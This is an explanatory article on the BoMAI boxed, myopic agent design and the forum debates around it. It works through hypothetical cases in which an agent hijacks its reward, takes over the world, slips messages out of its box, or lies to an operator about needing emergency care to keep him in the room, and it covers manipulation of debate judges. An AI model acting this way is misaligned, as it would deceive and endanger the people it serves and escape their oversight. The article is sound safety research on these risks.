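# BoMAI: can a sealed room and episode-by-episode reward remove an AI's motive to affect the outside world?

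## What is BoMAI, and what was it designed to prevent?

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is a theoretical design for an AI agent that learns from reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) as a general-purpose learner that would, after enough experience, have no reason to seek power over the outside world. The agent is "boxed" because it runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its text, replies to it and enters its reward. It works in episodes of fixed length and is "myopic" because it chooses its actions only to gain reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends that episode.

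Nobody could build BoMAI as specified, because the algorithm needs far more computation than any real machine can perform. It is a mathematical object, useful because researchers can prove things about it.

### Reward hijacking

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives an observation and a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Many researchers see this as a possible route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can solve any solvable task and that people can direct to a task of their choice. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, you construct a reward signal that expresses your satisfaction, write an algorithm that learns to maximise expected reward, and make sure that doing the task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do.

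The last requirement is the one that fails. Suppose a person reads an agent's research proposals and types in a score between 0 and 1 for each. A weak agent's best way to get a high score is to write a good proposal. But the score comes from a human being and passes through a keyboard, some wiring and a memory chip, and a capable enough agent might get control of any of these. If it could also stop people from taking that control back, it would get a score of 1 at every step for the rest of its existence, which is more than it could get through honest work.

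This is reward hijacking. Cohen and colleagues see it as the agent doing what it was built to do, since seizing the source of the reward is a way to maximise reward. AI systems exploit flaws in their objectives in smaller ways often enough that the researcher Victoria Krakovna keeps an annotated list of cases. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the later journal version of the BoMAI paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) remark that one could blame a careless designer for every entry on that list. That explanation fails for a very capable agent, because no designer can close every loophole in the procedure that delivers its reward.

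This worry draws on a broader idea, now known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Cohen and colleagues summarise the thesis as the claim that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. Resources and freedom from interference help with nearly any long-term project, so an agent that plans well will tend to seek them, even if it has no malice or desire to dominate, unless something about its situation makes them useless. BoMAI is an attempt to create such a situation.

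AIXI shows the problem most clearly. Marcus Hutter, one of BoMAI's three authors, had developed it earlier as a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its environment works, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, updates the weights as evidence arrives, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. One of those hypotheses is that reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. Cohen and colleagues argue that this hypothesis will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true. If some course of action would then let AIXI take over the world and fix its own reward at the maximum, AIXI would find it and carry it out. An agent with no such course of action available would not do this. The argument also implies that greater intelligence makes AIXI more dangerous, because it would better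 understand where its reward comes from.

### The algorithm step by step

BoMAI keeps most of AIXI's design but changes which rewards count and where the computer is placed. Each episode has $m$ timesteps, numbered from 0 to $m-1$. At timestep $j$ of episode $i$, the agent takes an action $a_{(i,j)}$, a text string of limited length that appears on the operator's screen. It then receives an observation $o_{(i,j)}$, which is the text the operator types back, and a reward $r_{(i,j)}$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<(i,j)}$ is the full record of actions, observations and rewards before that timestep.

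To plan, BoMAI predicts the results of its actions using a large collection of world-models. Each is a hypothesis that takes the history and the next action and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Every world-model $\nu$ starts with a prior weight $w(\nu)$ above zero, and the weights add up to 1. The prior gives less weight to models that need a lot of memory during an episode, which is used in the safety proof. As BoMAI gains experience, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that better predicted what happened gain weight relative to the others.

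For example, suppose there are only two world-models, each with a weight of 0.5. In the first, the operator rewards short answers, and in the second, he rewards correct ones. The agent gives a long, correct answer and gets a high reward. If the first model assigned that outcome a probability of 0.1 and the second assigned it 0.8, the update raises the second model's weight to $0.4/0.45$, or about 0.89.

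At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable world-model, $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$, and plans with it until the episode ends. In the toy case, AIXI would average over both hypotheses, giving the less probable one a weight of 11%. BoMAI ignores that hypothesis for the whole episode, though it may switch to it at the start of the next one. The later safety theorem is therefore about the one model that BoMAI plans with.

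The quantity it maximises is the expected reward for the remainder of the episode:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<(i,j)}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[\, r_{(i,j)} + r_{(i,j+1)} + \cdots + r_{(i,m-1)} \;\big|\; h_{<(i,j)} \,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule that maps any history to a choice of action (possibly a random one). $\mathbb{E}_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the average over everything that might happen if the agent follows $\pi$ and the world behaves as $\nu$ predicts. The bar followed by $h_{<(i,j)}$ means "given the history so far". The sum runs from the present timestep's reward, $r_{(i,j)}$, to the last reward of the same episode, $r_{(i,m-1)}$. With $m = 100$ and $j = 97$, three rewards remain, so the value is between 0 and 3. BoMAI's policy for the episode is whichever $\pi$ makes $V$ largest under $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$.

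BoMAI is myopic only because that sum stops at the end of the episode, timestep $m-1$. Rewards within the episode count equally, however late they come, and rewards after it don't count at all. BoMAI would therefore turn down a move that loses 0.1 reward now and gains 50 in the next episode. The safety argument depends on this property, because a plan that needs the outside world can only produce reward after the door has opened, when the episode's rewards have already been given.

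### The operator and the mentor

Two people with different roles take part in running BoMAI. One of them, the operator, sits in the sealed room, reads the screen, types replies and gives the reward. He is there because nobody knows how to write a program that scores, for example, a promising research agenda. Cohen and colleagues say outright that his presence is not a safety measure, and they would replace him with an automatic scorer for simple tasks.

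BoMAI relies on the human mentor to explore. Reinforcement learners need some exploration because a learner that always does what currently looks best may never discover something better. The usual method is to try actions at random, which works where mistakes are reversible, but in a general environment some are permanent. Cleverer exploration can be worse. Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) first presented the design, and in the comments he explained that the information-seeking strategies he had considered were unsafe because of their "insatiable curiosity", which would require an agent to try killing everyone just to check that this wasn't an odd cheat code for reward. In BoMAI's exploratory episodes, the mentor instead chooses every action, while the operator goes on replying and rewarding as before.

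How often this happens depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn. Alongside its world-models it has a set of hypotheses about the mentor's policy. Before each episode it calculates the expected information gain, $\mathrm{IG}$, which measures how far its beliefs about both the world and the mentor would shift, on average, if the mentor took over. The probability of exploring is then

$$p_{exp} = \min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$$

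where $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designers set. A well-informed BoMAI expects to learn little, so it rarely calls on the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues prove that exploration dies away, and the proof is a budget argument. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, which they measure as the entropy of its prior, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. There is only so much information to gain, and exploring tends to use it up. The result is a bound on the squared exploration probabilities, summed over all episodes:

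$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_{exp}^2 \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

The denominator contains the prior weights of the mentor's true policy, $\pi^h$, and of the true world, $\mu$. If each weight were one in a million, the bound would be a trillion times $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, and under a prior spread over all computable worlds the weights would probably be much smaller. So the theorem guarantees that exploration fades but doesn't help estimate when. It also doesn't imply that the mentor's work ever ends. An exploration probability of $1/i$ in episode $i$ would satisfy a bound of this kind, because the squares have a finite sum, but the agent would keep calling on the mentor forever, at longer and longer intervals. The paper suggests that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, or that people could dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with the agent's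 performance, giving up any guarantee of further improvement.

### Human-level performance

An agent that did nothing would be perfectly safe, so the design also needs a result about competence. Cohen and colleagues' "Human-Level Intelligence" theorem compares BoMAI's true expected reward at the start of each episode with the reward the mentor could expect if he took over from the same history. For any fixed positive margin, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes, with probability 1.

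The proof starts from the fact that BoMAI's exploration fades. BoMAI must therefore have stopped expecting to learn much from the mentor, which can only happen if its chosen world-model already predicts the results of the mentor's behaviour well. A separate argument shows that the model also becomes accurate about the results of BoMAI's own behaviour. Inside the model, BoMAI's policy is at least as good as the mentor's, because BoMAI picked it as the best of all policies. Since the model is nearly right about both policies, BoMAI's policy must also be at least nearly as good as the mentor's in reality.

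This requires Prior Support, the assumption that the true world is among BoMAI's world-models and the mentor's true policy is among its hypotheses about the mentor. One way to guarantee this is to include every computable function, which works as long as a computer with access to random bits could simulate the world. That is a mild assumption about the world, but the approach is computationally impractical because BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world in detail, along with an enormous number of alternatives.

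"Human-level" here refers to reward, which is whatever the operator gives. If he rewards answers that sound right to him, BoMAI becomes at least as good as the mentor at sounding right to him, a limitation Cohen conceded in the forum discussion. Cohen and colleagues also expect BoMAI to become vastly superhuman, because it would draw every available conclusion from its observations, which no person comes close to doing. They suggest that, given enough data relevant to cancer, it could propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor was no good at the subject. They label this speculation, and the theorem does not show that BoMAI would surpass the mentor.

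Planning also takes a lot of computation. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that the search for the best sequence of actions grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With only two possible actions per timestep and a hundred timesteps, there are already about $10^{30}$ sequences, and BoMAI's actions are whole strings of text. Cohen replied that a practical version would use a search that needs less computation, and that one would have to check whether each such shortcut broke the safety property. In print, Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "not remotely tractable" and defend it by analogy with minimax, an idealised game-playing method without which, they say, nobody could have conceived of the chess and Go program AlphaZero. That is a fair defence of doing the theory, but it leaves open how much of the result would hold for an agent that somebody could run.

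### From forum post to journal

The design changed considerably in response to criticism. Cohen posted it in early 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, before he felt comfortable releasing it where other academics might cite it. He offered at least $365 in prizes for comments, provided enough people commented. Wei Dai won $180, including $120 for the worry that a short program simulating aliens who predict accurately might pass for a good world-model. Paul Christiano won $145, including $90 for finding a flaw in the prior. The original prior was meant to favour fast world-models, but he showed that a model could avoid the penalty for slowness by computing its predictions in advance and storing them in a table.

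Cohen revised the prior and released the paper as a preprint in May 2019. The forum post had called the agent "benign", but Dai objected that the word hardly fits an agent that would hack its operator's mind for reward, so Cohen changed it to "unambitious" in the paper. The paper still uses "benign" as a technical term for a kind of world-model. A later revision replaced the prior altogether, removed an "amnesia antechamber" meant to wipe the departing operator's memory, and reduced the forum post's four assumptions to two. The peer-reviewed version, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared on 3 April 2020 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major conference on artificial intelligence.

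The 2021 article in an IEEE information theory journal keeps the same room, algorithm and wording of both assumptions. Its main technical addition is a complete formula for the prior. The earlier paper left part of the prior unspecified and required its entropy to be finite, because otherwise the bound would not limit exploration. Cohen and colleagues prove in the 2021 article that the entropy is finite.

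They also sketch two variants meant to produce answers that are correct, not just convincing. In one, two agents debate in front of an operator inside the sealed room, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The other has no reward. The operator states how likely he thinks a described event is, and the agent aims to make such forecasts accurate.

Both versions of the paper support the second assumption, which concerns how much memory different world-models need, with the same ten simulated environments from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of test problems for reinforcement learners. Cohen and colleagues compared the size of each environment with the width of the smallest neural network that did better than the median, and found that larger environments tended to need wider networks. In the journal version, they move this comparison from an appendix into the main text without adding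 data points, and say they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter".

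## Why would a sealed room and episode-by-episode reward remove the motive to change the outside world?

BoMAI's objective ignores everything after the current episode. The designers must also ensure that nothing it causes outside the room can increase its reward before the episode ends, so opening the door ends the episode.

### The room and the door

BoMAI's computer is in a room with a single door, and the operator sits inside with it. The computer has no network connection and runs a formally verified operating system, meaning one mathematically proved to behave as specified. The design requires that no information leave the room while the door is closed. This is hard to achieve, and Cohen and colleagues propose a way of building the walls that is meant to do it.

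To leave the room, the operator presses a button, but the door opens only after the computer has finished the episode without him. For every remaining timestep, BoMAI receives a reward of 0 and an empty string of text as its observation. If the operator presses the button after step 40 of 100, BoMAI receives 60 rewards of 0 while the door is still shut, so when he steps outside, there is no reward left in that episode for him to influence.

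Each episode also has a time limit, which Cohen and colleagues add only to ensure that the episode ends. The number of timesteps is fixed, but each timestep lasts as long as the operator takes to reply, so an episode could otherwise go on forever. After the operator leaves, nothing happens until an operator starts the next episode, when the door locks again. BoMAI therefore never earns reward while the door is open.

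BoMAI's operator is not there as a safety measure, but it matters a great deal that he is inside the sealed room. In the older idea of an AI box, only the computer is inside, and a person outside reads its output and is free to act on it. In a July 2020 forum post called *The “AI Debate” Debate*, Cohen described this as "a box with a giant hole in it", because the reader is a channel to the rest of the world. For tasks that a machine can score, BoMAI's room would contain that machine instead of the operator. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen gave the example of an automatic system that reads BoMAI's text as an amino acid sequence, synthesises the protein, measures some feature of it and sets the reward accordingly. He added that this example should make people look harder at how impermeable the box is.

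### The four-step argument

Cohen and colleagues argue from three premises to a conclusion, and the premises rest on quite different kinds of support.

1. BoMAI selects actions only to maximise the reward of its current episode. This is true by construction, because the sum that it maximises stops there.
2. BoMAI cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode. This is a claim about physics and building work, and it is false if the walls leak.
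3. By that time, BoMAI has already received its rewards for the episode. The order of events at the door guarantees this, provided that nobody can change the reward record afterwards.
4. So affecting the outside world in any particular way is not useful for getting the reward that BoMAI is maximising.

BoMAI will certainly affect the outside world, because the purpose of running it is to give the operator promising research proposals to act on after leaving the room. The argument is only that BoMAI has no reason to prefer one outside effect to another. It could still seek power inside the room, for example over the operator's judgement, since that would raise the current episode's reward.

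The argument also doesn't rely on keeping BoMAI ignorant. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that there is an outside world, even though it never observes it directly. They claim that BoMAI would keep doing its tasks even if it were omniscient and could see how to take over and hijack its reward. If the premises hold, that knowledge is no use to BoMAI, because taking over couldn't increase its reward for the current episode, which is all it tries to maximize.

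### The causal diagram

The BoMAI papers also present the situation as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first can directly influence the second. In simplified form, the arrows that matter make up two chains:

$$\text{actions}_i \to \text{room}_i \to \text{rewards}_i$$

$$\text{room}_i \to \text{outside world} \to \text{room}_{i+1} \to \text{rewards}_{i+1}$$

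The subscripts are episode numbers. BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world when the operator leaves between episodes, and the effects can reach BoMAI when he returns. Suppose BoMAI gives him excellent investment advice in episode 7. He goes home, gets rich, and gratefully gives higher rewards in episode 8. But BoMAI considered only episode 7's rewards when it chose its actions in that episode, and no chain of arrows runs from those actions out into the world and back to episode 7's rewards.

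The BoMAI papers use a concept from Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, to explain why the agent lacks a motive if the causal chain is missing. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with nodes for the agent's decisions and for the utility it maximises (here, the reward). The agent has an *intervention incentive* on some part of the world if it could get more expected utility by being able to set that part however it liked. Everitt and colleagues prove that, after deleting any arrows that bring the agent information it has no use for, an intervention incentive on a node is possible if and only if a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forwards) leads from that node to a utility node.

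Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this definition is too broad. Under it, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot bring that about. They proposed a stricter notion, the control incentive, which requires a path from the agent's decision, through the part of the world in question, to its utility. Their example is a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer can have a control incentive on attendance. Illness among the students also affects the results, but the decision cannot change who gets ill, so the lecturer has no control incentive on illness.

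BoMAI needs the stricter notion because, under the broad one, it has an incentive on the outside world. Events outside before an episode affect the reward by influencing which operator comes in and what mood he is in. An agent that could magically control those earlier events would do so, but BoMAI's actions come too late to change them. Cohen and colleagues therefore say that there is no *actionable* intervention incentive on the state of the outside world, and they note that an actionable intervention incentive is also called a "control incentive". A later paper, *Agent Incentives* (2021), uses the terms "value of control" for the broad notion and "instrumental control incentive" for the strict one.

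The graphical test is much more informative when the path is absent, because then there is no incentive whatever the numbers are. BoMAI's designers therefore don't need to know how gullible the operator is or how clever BoMAI might become. If the path exists, there might be an incentive, depending on the numbers. Carey and colleagues restrict their definitions to a single decision. An episode contains $m$ decisions, but BoMAI settles on a policy at the start, and we can treat that choice as the single decision.

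*Agent Incentives* lists some important limits of this kind of analysis. Someone has to know the causal relationships already, so the diagram is accurate only if the real room blocks the influence that the missing arrow would represent. The method also can't compare the strength of different incentives. If BoMAI lost its myopia or its room were no longer sealed, the diagram would show that a motive to change the outside world was possible, but not how strong it was, which would require numbers.

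### What happens if you remove one half

In an invented example, an episode has 100 timesteps, and honest work earns a reward of 0.8 at each, or 80 per episode.

Suppose BoMAI, as designed, could persuade the operator to leave after step 40 and begin a project that would eventually put BoMAI in charge of a country. BoMAI would earn $40 \times 0.8 = 32$ and then get sixty zeros. It would earn 80 by doing the honest work, so it does that instead, whatever the project's chance of success. BoMAI could also save its pitch for the very last step and let the operator start the project after the episode had finished normally. It would then keep nearly all of its 80, but the project would add nothing to it. The outside world would therefore be useless to BoMAI even without the zeros for leaving early, because nothing that happens there can add to its total reward.

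Now keep the room but remove the myopia, so that the agent also counts the rewards of the next ten episodes. Honest work is worth $11 \times 80 = 880$. If the operator leaves after step 40, suppose that the project succeeds with probability $p$, in which case the agent gets the full reward of 100 in each of the ten later episodes. If the project fails, they go on yielding 80. The plan is then worth

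$$32 + 10\,[\,100p + 80(1-p)\,] = 832 + 200p$$

which is more than 880 whenever $p$ is above 0.24. An agent that counted a hundred further episodes would need a probability of only 0.024, because the sacrifice stays at 48 while the prize gets ten times bigger. And if the agent could make its pitch at the end of the episode without losing any reward, any chance of success at all would be enough. Perfect walls don't help here. The operator leaves through the door, exactly as the designers intended, and the plan pays off when somebody starts the next episode.

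In the opposite case, the agent cares only about the current episode, but the room isn't sealed and the agent can send a message out while the episode is running. If a successful message gets someone or something outside to take control of the reward and fix it at 1 from step 31 onwards, the agent earns $30 \times 0.8 + 70 \times 1 = 94$. If the message works with probability $q$ and a failed attempt does no harm, the expected reward is $80 + 14q$, which is more than the 80 it would expect without sending a message for any $q$ above zero. Only the prospect of losing reward by trying could deter the agent. If sending the message meant losing one step's reward of 0.8, the attempt would be worthwhile only if $q$ were above about 0.06.

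An agent that can reach the outside world during an episode can benefit from gaining power there even if it cares only about reward within that episode, as long as it gains the power soon enough to use it. Shorter episodes make this harder, but they also leave less time to do the task honestly.

### Debate with and without a box

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a well-known safety proposal, has the same structure as the leaky case. It proposes training AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then judges which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. A debater that tries only to win the current debate is about as myopic as BoMAI, but the judge is not confined to a sealed room.

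One commenter on the 2019 forum post asked Cohen whether debate was benign, which he then defined as having no instrumental goals outside the box. Cohen said no, because either debater has an incentive to get the operator to create another artificial agent that would take over the world, replace the operator and settle the debate in that debater's favour. As in the earlier example of the message through the wall, the debater can gain reward by influencing the outside world. Here the reward is the verdict, and the message gets out through the judge.

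Cohen set out the case more fully in the 2020 post, where he asked how many observations ahead a superintelligent chatbot would have to plan before it became dangerous. The chatbot prints one word at a time, and the operator can type text in return. He was fairly sure that a chatbot that cared only about the very next observation would never construct an existentially dangerous argument. He thought that one with a long enough horizon would very likely take over the world to control what it observed. One could try to stay safe by starting with short debates and gradually lengthening them until they became useful. Cohen didn't dismiss this "tiptoe approach", but he pointed out that the dangerous length may vary a lot from topic to topic, and that a debate about how to stop bad actors from deploying dangerous AGI might be particularly risky.

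A commenter questioned whether even the shortest horizon was safe. If the researchers go on holiday for a month and nobody else can type the next character, the "next observation" is a month away, and an agent that can print unlimited text has plenty of time to set something up in the outside world. Cohen replied that his chatbot prints only one word per step. The commenter accepted that this was probably safe but called it totally useless, and Cohen agreed that it was useless. The objection still exposes a weakness in counting steps as a safety measure, since a step can last any amount of time. BoMAI's room avoids this weakness because nothing gets out while the operator is thinking, however long he takes to reply.

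Cohen doubted that the second debater would offer much protection if both debaters were pushing the operator in dangerous directions, even though it has good reason to expose its opponent's tricks. He compared them to two equally good basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite ends of the three-point line. Their shots may knock each other away for a while, but he thought one of the players would probably score.

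Paul Christiano, one of the three people behind the debate proposal, replied with a different objection: if your AI could easily kill you to win a debate, then somebody else's AI has probably already killed you to take your money. On this view, making debate safe without also making it competitive with other AI systems matters mainly to a developer with a very large lead. Cohen expected the top one or two teams to have a lead of at least a few months, and Christiano disagreed. Christiano was questioning how useful a box would be, and he didn't dispute here that a debater without one has the incentive Cohen described.

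In the 2019 discussion, after Cohen's "No!", the commenter suggested a fix, which was to put the debaters and the judge in a box with a door that automatically ends the episode when it opens. Cohen answered that adding a human explorer and the amnesia chamber his design still had would more or less give you BoMAI. He thought the boxed debate might be benign without the amnesia chamber, but he didn't know how to show it. By 2020 he was recommending the box outright, because a debater in it gains nothing by tricking the judge into leaving to run some code. Leaving settles the debate before the code runs.

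The 2021 version of the design adds a rule that both debaters lose if the door opens early. This departs from the usual zero-sum rule because, if an early exit gave the win to whoever was ahead, the leader would benefit from driving the judge out of the room. The new rule removes that incentive, but a debater that is certain to lose anyway still has nothing to lose by getting the door opened. That could ruin a debate, but the debater would still gain nothing from changing the outside world.

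The same problem arises even without a reward to hijack. In the forecasting variant of BoMAI, the agent aims to make the operator's predictions accurate. Cohen and colleagues note that without the box, this agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something that predicts better.

### Useless in fact, or only believed to be useless?

BoMAI chooses its actions according to the reward its world-model predicts, and it has to learn that model from experience. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "properly unambitious" if acting on the outside world would not in fact increase its reward. For the agent to be unambitious in practice, its world-model must also predict this.

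In the invented example, suppose the room and the myopia are both in place, but BoMAI's current world-model wrongly predicts that an operator who leaves after step 40 will, with probability 0.9, arrange for BoMAI to get a reward of 1 at each of the remaining sixty steps. According to that model, getting him to leave is worth $32 + 0.9 \times 60 = 86$, which is better than 80. BoMAI would talk him into leaving and get a reward of 0 at each of those sixty steps. It would then give the mistaken world-model less weight, but the operator would already be outside, following whatever instructions BoMAI had given him.

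Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to get past this stage early. If the door opened early in a few episodes, BoMAI would learn that no more reward follows, and the human mentor could reinforce this during exploratory episodes. They think BoMAI would learn this well before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never sees, to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, since the door rule is simpler than the outside world, but their argument is informal, and they call it "hand-waving" themselves.

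One commenter on the forum post wondered if a box that didn't really work could still provide some of the benefit, as long as the agent believed it did. An agent that was sure the room was sealed would have no reason to try sending a message out. But its good behaviour would then depend on it staying wrong about its surroundings, even though it is a very capable learner.

A true belief is safer to rely on, but experience won't necessarily produce one. BoMAI's predictions become accurate for the actions that it and the mentor take. If all goes well, neither ever carries out a plan that works through the outside world, so experience never tests BoMAI's predictions about such plans.

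## How does the operator's freedom to leave shape what the agent does inside the room?

Once BoMAI has learned that it gets no more reward after the door opens, it has a good reason to keep the door shut. In the earlier invented example, honest work earns 0.8 at each of 100 timesteps. If the operator leaves after step 40, BoMAI gets zero for the remaining 60 timesteps and so loses 48 in reward. It therefore benefits from every further timestep the operator stays.

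The operator's freedom to leave affects BoMAI's answers whenever an honest answer might lead him to leave. Suppose he comes in for a proof, and BoMAI could finish it at step 40. If he would then enter a reward of 1 and leave, BoMAI would earn more reward by withholding the last lemma until step 100.

That wastes an afternoon. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai gave a case in which the operator could get hurt.

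### The medical question

Dai's operator describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. Suppose he does. If BoMAI tells him so, he leaves, and it gets zero reward for the rest of the episode. If it says no and he believes it, it keeps getting rewards, so BoMAI says no.

Suppose the operator asks at step 40, after giving a reward of 0.8 at each of the 39 earlier steps. If BoMAI truthfully answers yes, he is impressed, gives a reward of 1 and leaves, so BoMAI's total is $31.2 + 1 = 32.2$. If BoMAI falsely answers no, he is doubtful and gives only 0.5, but he stays for sixty more steps at 0.8 each, so the total is $31.2 + 0.5 + 48 = 79.7$.

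The lie doesn't even need to work well. Let $s$ be the probability that he stays after the lie, $t$ the probability that he stays after the truth, and $c$ the reward that BoMAI gives up at that step by lying. The lie pays when

$$48\,(s - t) > c$$

The reward for a single step is at most 1, so $c$ is also at most 1. The lie therefore increases the agent's expected reward once it makes the operator about 2.1 percentage points more likely to stay.

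BoMAI would lose reward if the operator collapsed, because he could no longer type it in. But his health affects BoMAI's reward only until the episode ends, and if he collapses after step 70, BoMAI has still earned thirty more steps of reward than it would have by sending him to hospital.

Dai conceded that this was maybe not a big deal, but he thought it counted against the claim that BoMAI would keep doing whatever task people gave it. Cohen accepted that he had been "a bit sloppy" and replied that the operator must be able to turn the task into a reward without leaving the room. He said that giving an answer that sounds plausible to the operator meets this condition, but giving the true answer to a difficult question doesn't. He thought this covered Dai's example.

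The operator's judgment of an answer explains only part of BoMAI's behavior. In the calculation above, the honest answer was more plausible than the lie, and the operator rewarded it more highly. BoMAI still got more total reward over the episode by lying, because the operator could end the episode by leaving the room.

The bias shrinks as the episode goes on. Telling the truth can reduce the agent's reward by 48 with sixty steps left, by 4 with five left, and by nothing at the last step. An operator who knows this could wait until the end to ask any question whose answer might make him leave. That works for a question about a stock, but one about chest pain may be too urgent to wait.

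### One reward at the end

As a fix, Dai also suggested letting the operator enter one total whenever he liked, or several scores of which only the last would count. BoMAI can plan without a reward at every step because it chooses a policy for the whole episode at the start. Cohen agreed that the operator could give just one reward, and added that entering it would end the episode.

In Cohen's version, BoMAI has no reason to discourage the operator from going to hospital, as long as he stays calm enough to enter a reward before he leaves. If he reads the advice to go, types a 1 and leaves, BoMAI gets the highest total it can, and keeping him there for sixty more steps would add nothing. BoMAI also no longer has a reason to hold back the last lemma of a proof.

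Dai rightly claimed only that this would "partially address" his example. An operator with chest pains may leave without typing a score. If leaving that way counts as zero reward, BoMAI again has a reason to play down the symptoms, at least until he has typed one. The operator also scores the answer before any doctor has examined him, so if reassurance pleases him more than alarm does, BoMAI gains by reassuring him, however an early exit is scored.

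If the last score before the operator leaves is the one that counts, BoMAI can also have a reason to make him leave. Suppose he gives a flawed proof a 1, the maximum score, and then starts checking it line by line. BoMAI can't gain any more reward but could lose up to a full point, so it does best to get him out of the room before he finds the mistake, perhaps by falsely telling him that he has symptoms of a serious illness. Cohen's rule avoids this because entering a score ends the episode, so the operator can't revise it.

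A single reward would also give BoMAI less to learn from, one number per episode instead of a hundred. Cohen and colleagues kept a reward at every timestep in the published design, so BoMAI still has an incentive to prolong the episode.

### Answers that convince

The operator still gives the reward, even if the timing changes. BoMAI is unambitious only about the outside world, and the operator is in the box with it. If the easiest way to get full reward is to flatter, mislead or manipulate him, BoMAI will do so. Cohen confirmed in the forum discussion that the design offers no guarantee about what happens to the operator.

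The paper also acknowledges that BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing solution, and that correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognise it. If he can check a proof line by line, a convincing proof is nearly certain to be correct, but a ten-year research plan could convince him and still be badly wrong.

Dai expected them to be far apart. He put the probability above 0.9 that hypnosis, or something like it, would be the best way to get full reward if the episode allowed enough exchanges and long enough answers. He was more worried about two other possibilities than about hypnosis itself. BoMAI might persuade the operator to adopt a world view that implies he should be very generous to it, or it might give him a series of answers that feel extremely insightful and keep him asking for more.

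Cohen expected manipulating the operator to be pretty hard compared with other tasks, but he agreed with a commenter that BoMAI would never solve a problem more difficult than "hacking the human operator". This seriously limits the agent's usefulness, though the same discussion suggested that an easily swayed operator might also act as a safety valve.

Cohen and colleagues' main answer is that deceiving the operator isn't an existential danger, so people can tinker with the setup until it works, as they do with current AI systems. In their example, BoMAI offers a convincing solution that turns out to be faulty. Several operators who have learned from the mistake then listen to its next idea, and an episode later they ask it for the strongest case against that idea. If BoMAI persuades them that the idea will fail, they will be even more competent when they hear the next one.

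Dai objected to such schemes because BoMAI would optimise the criticism to sound good too. The team would then need a criticism of the criticism, and so on through an exponentially growing tree of arguments. Cohen accepted this, but he expected operators to become noticeably better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning, at which point sound reasoning would be a good way for BoMAI to seem convincing. Dai thought a person might instead have many blind spots for BoMAI to explore, and he didn't know how anyone could settle the matter without a superintelligent AI to test.

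A second AI could do the criticising, as in the debate proposal of Irving and colleagues, but Dai also objected to this, because a debater that is about to lose can claim that its opponent is hacking the judge's mind and that the judge must stop reading. Cohen tentatively suggested that the judge should obey and give the accuser a 25% chance of victory. Dai pointed out that a debater who really was hacking the judge would then win 75% of the time even when caught. Cohen then relied on the assumption that exposing such a trick is easier than pulling it off, in which case the judge could demand an explanation. Cohen had little to add when Dai asked for reasons to believe this.

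Cohen's original idea was to base BoMAI's reward on the accuracy of a prediction made by the operator. After reading BoMAI's answer, the operator would get a randomly chosen prediction task, such as predicting whether a certain compound will suppress a certain protein, and would make his prediction before leaving. Someone would later score it against the facts. BoMAI would plan only with models in which its answer has no effect on those facts.

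BoMAI now loses reward if it gives the operator a false belief that spoils his prediction, but the true beliefs it gives him may not be the ones he asked for. Cohen expected that, under the obvious scoring rule, BoMAI would just tell the operator to predict that nothing will work, since most things don't. It might also answer a question about cancer with a lesson in economics, if the operator had more to learn there. Cohen hoped a better scoring rule and prediction tasks related to the question would help, but he didn't express much confidence in the approach.

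### The watcher

Cohen also proposed putting a second person in the box. A partition would divide the room, and the second person would watch the operator for signs of hypnosis or of an attempt to communicate with him. His only power would be to end the episode at once if he saw either. In a later comment, Cohen let this monitor set the whole episode's rewards to 0.

The extra power matters because the threat of ending the episode may not be enough to deter manipulation. Suppose successful manipulation raises the reward from 0.8 to 1 at every remaining step, and the monitor catches an attempt with probability $d$. If the operator can only end the episode, BoMAI risks losing 0.8 per remaining step to gain 0.2, so an attempt raises its expected reward whenever $d$ is below 0.2, however late in the episode it happens.

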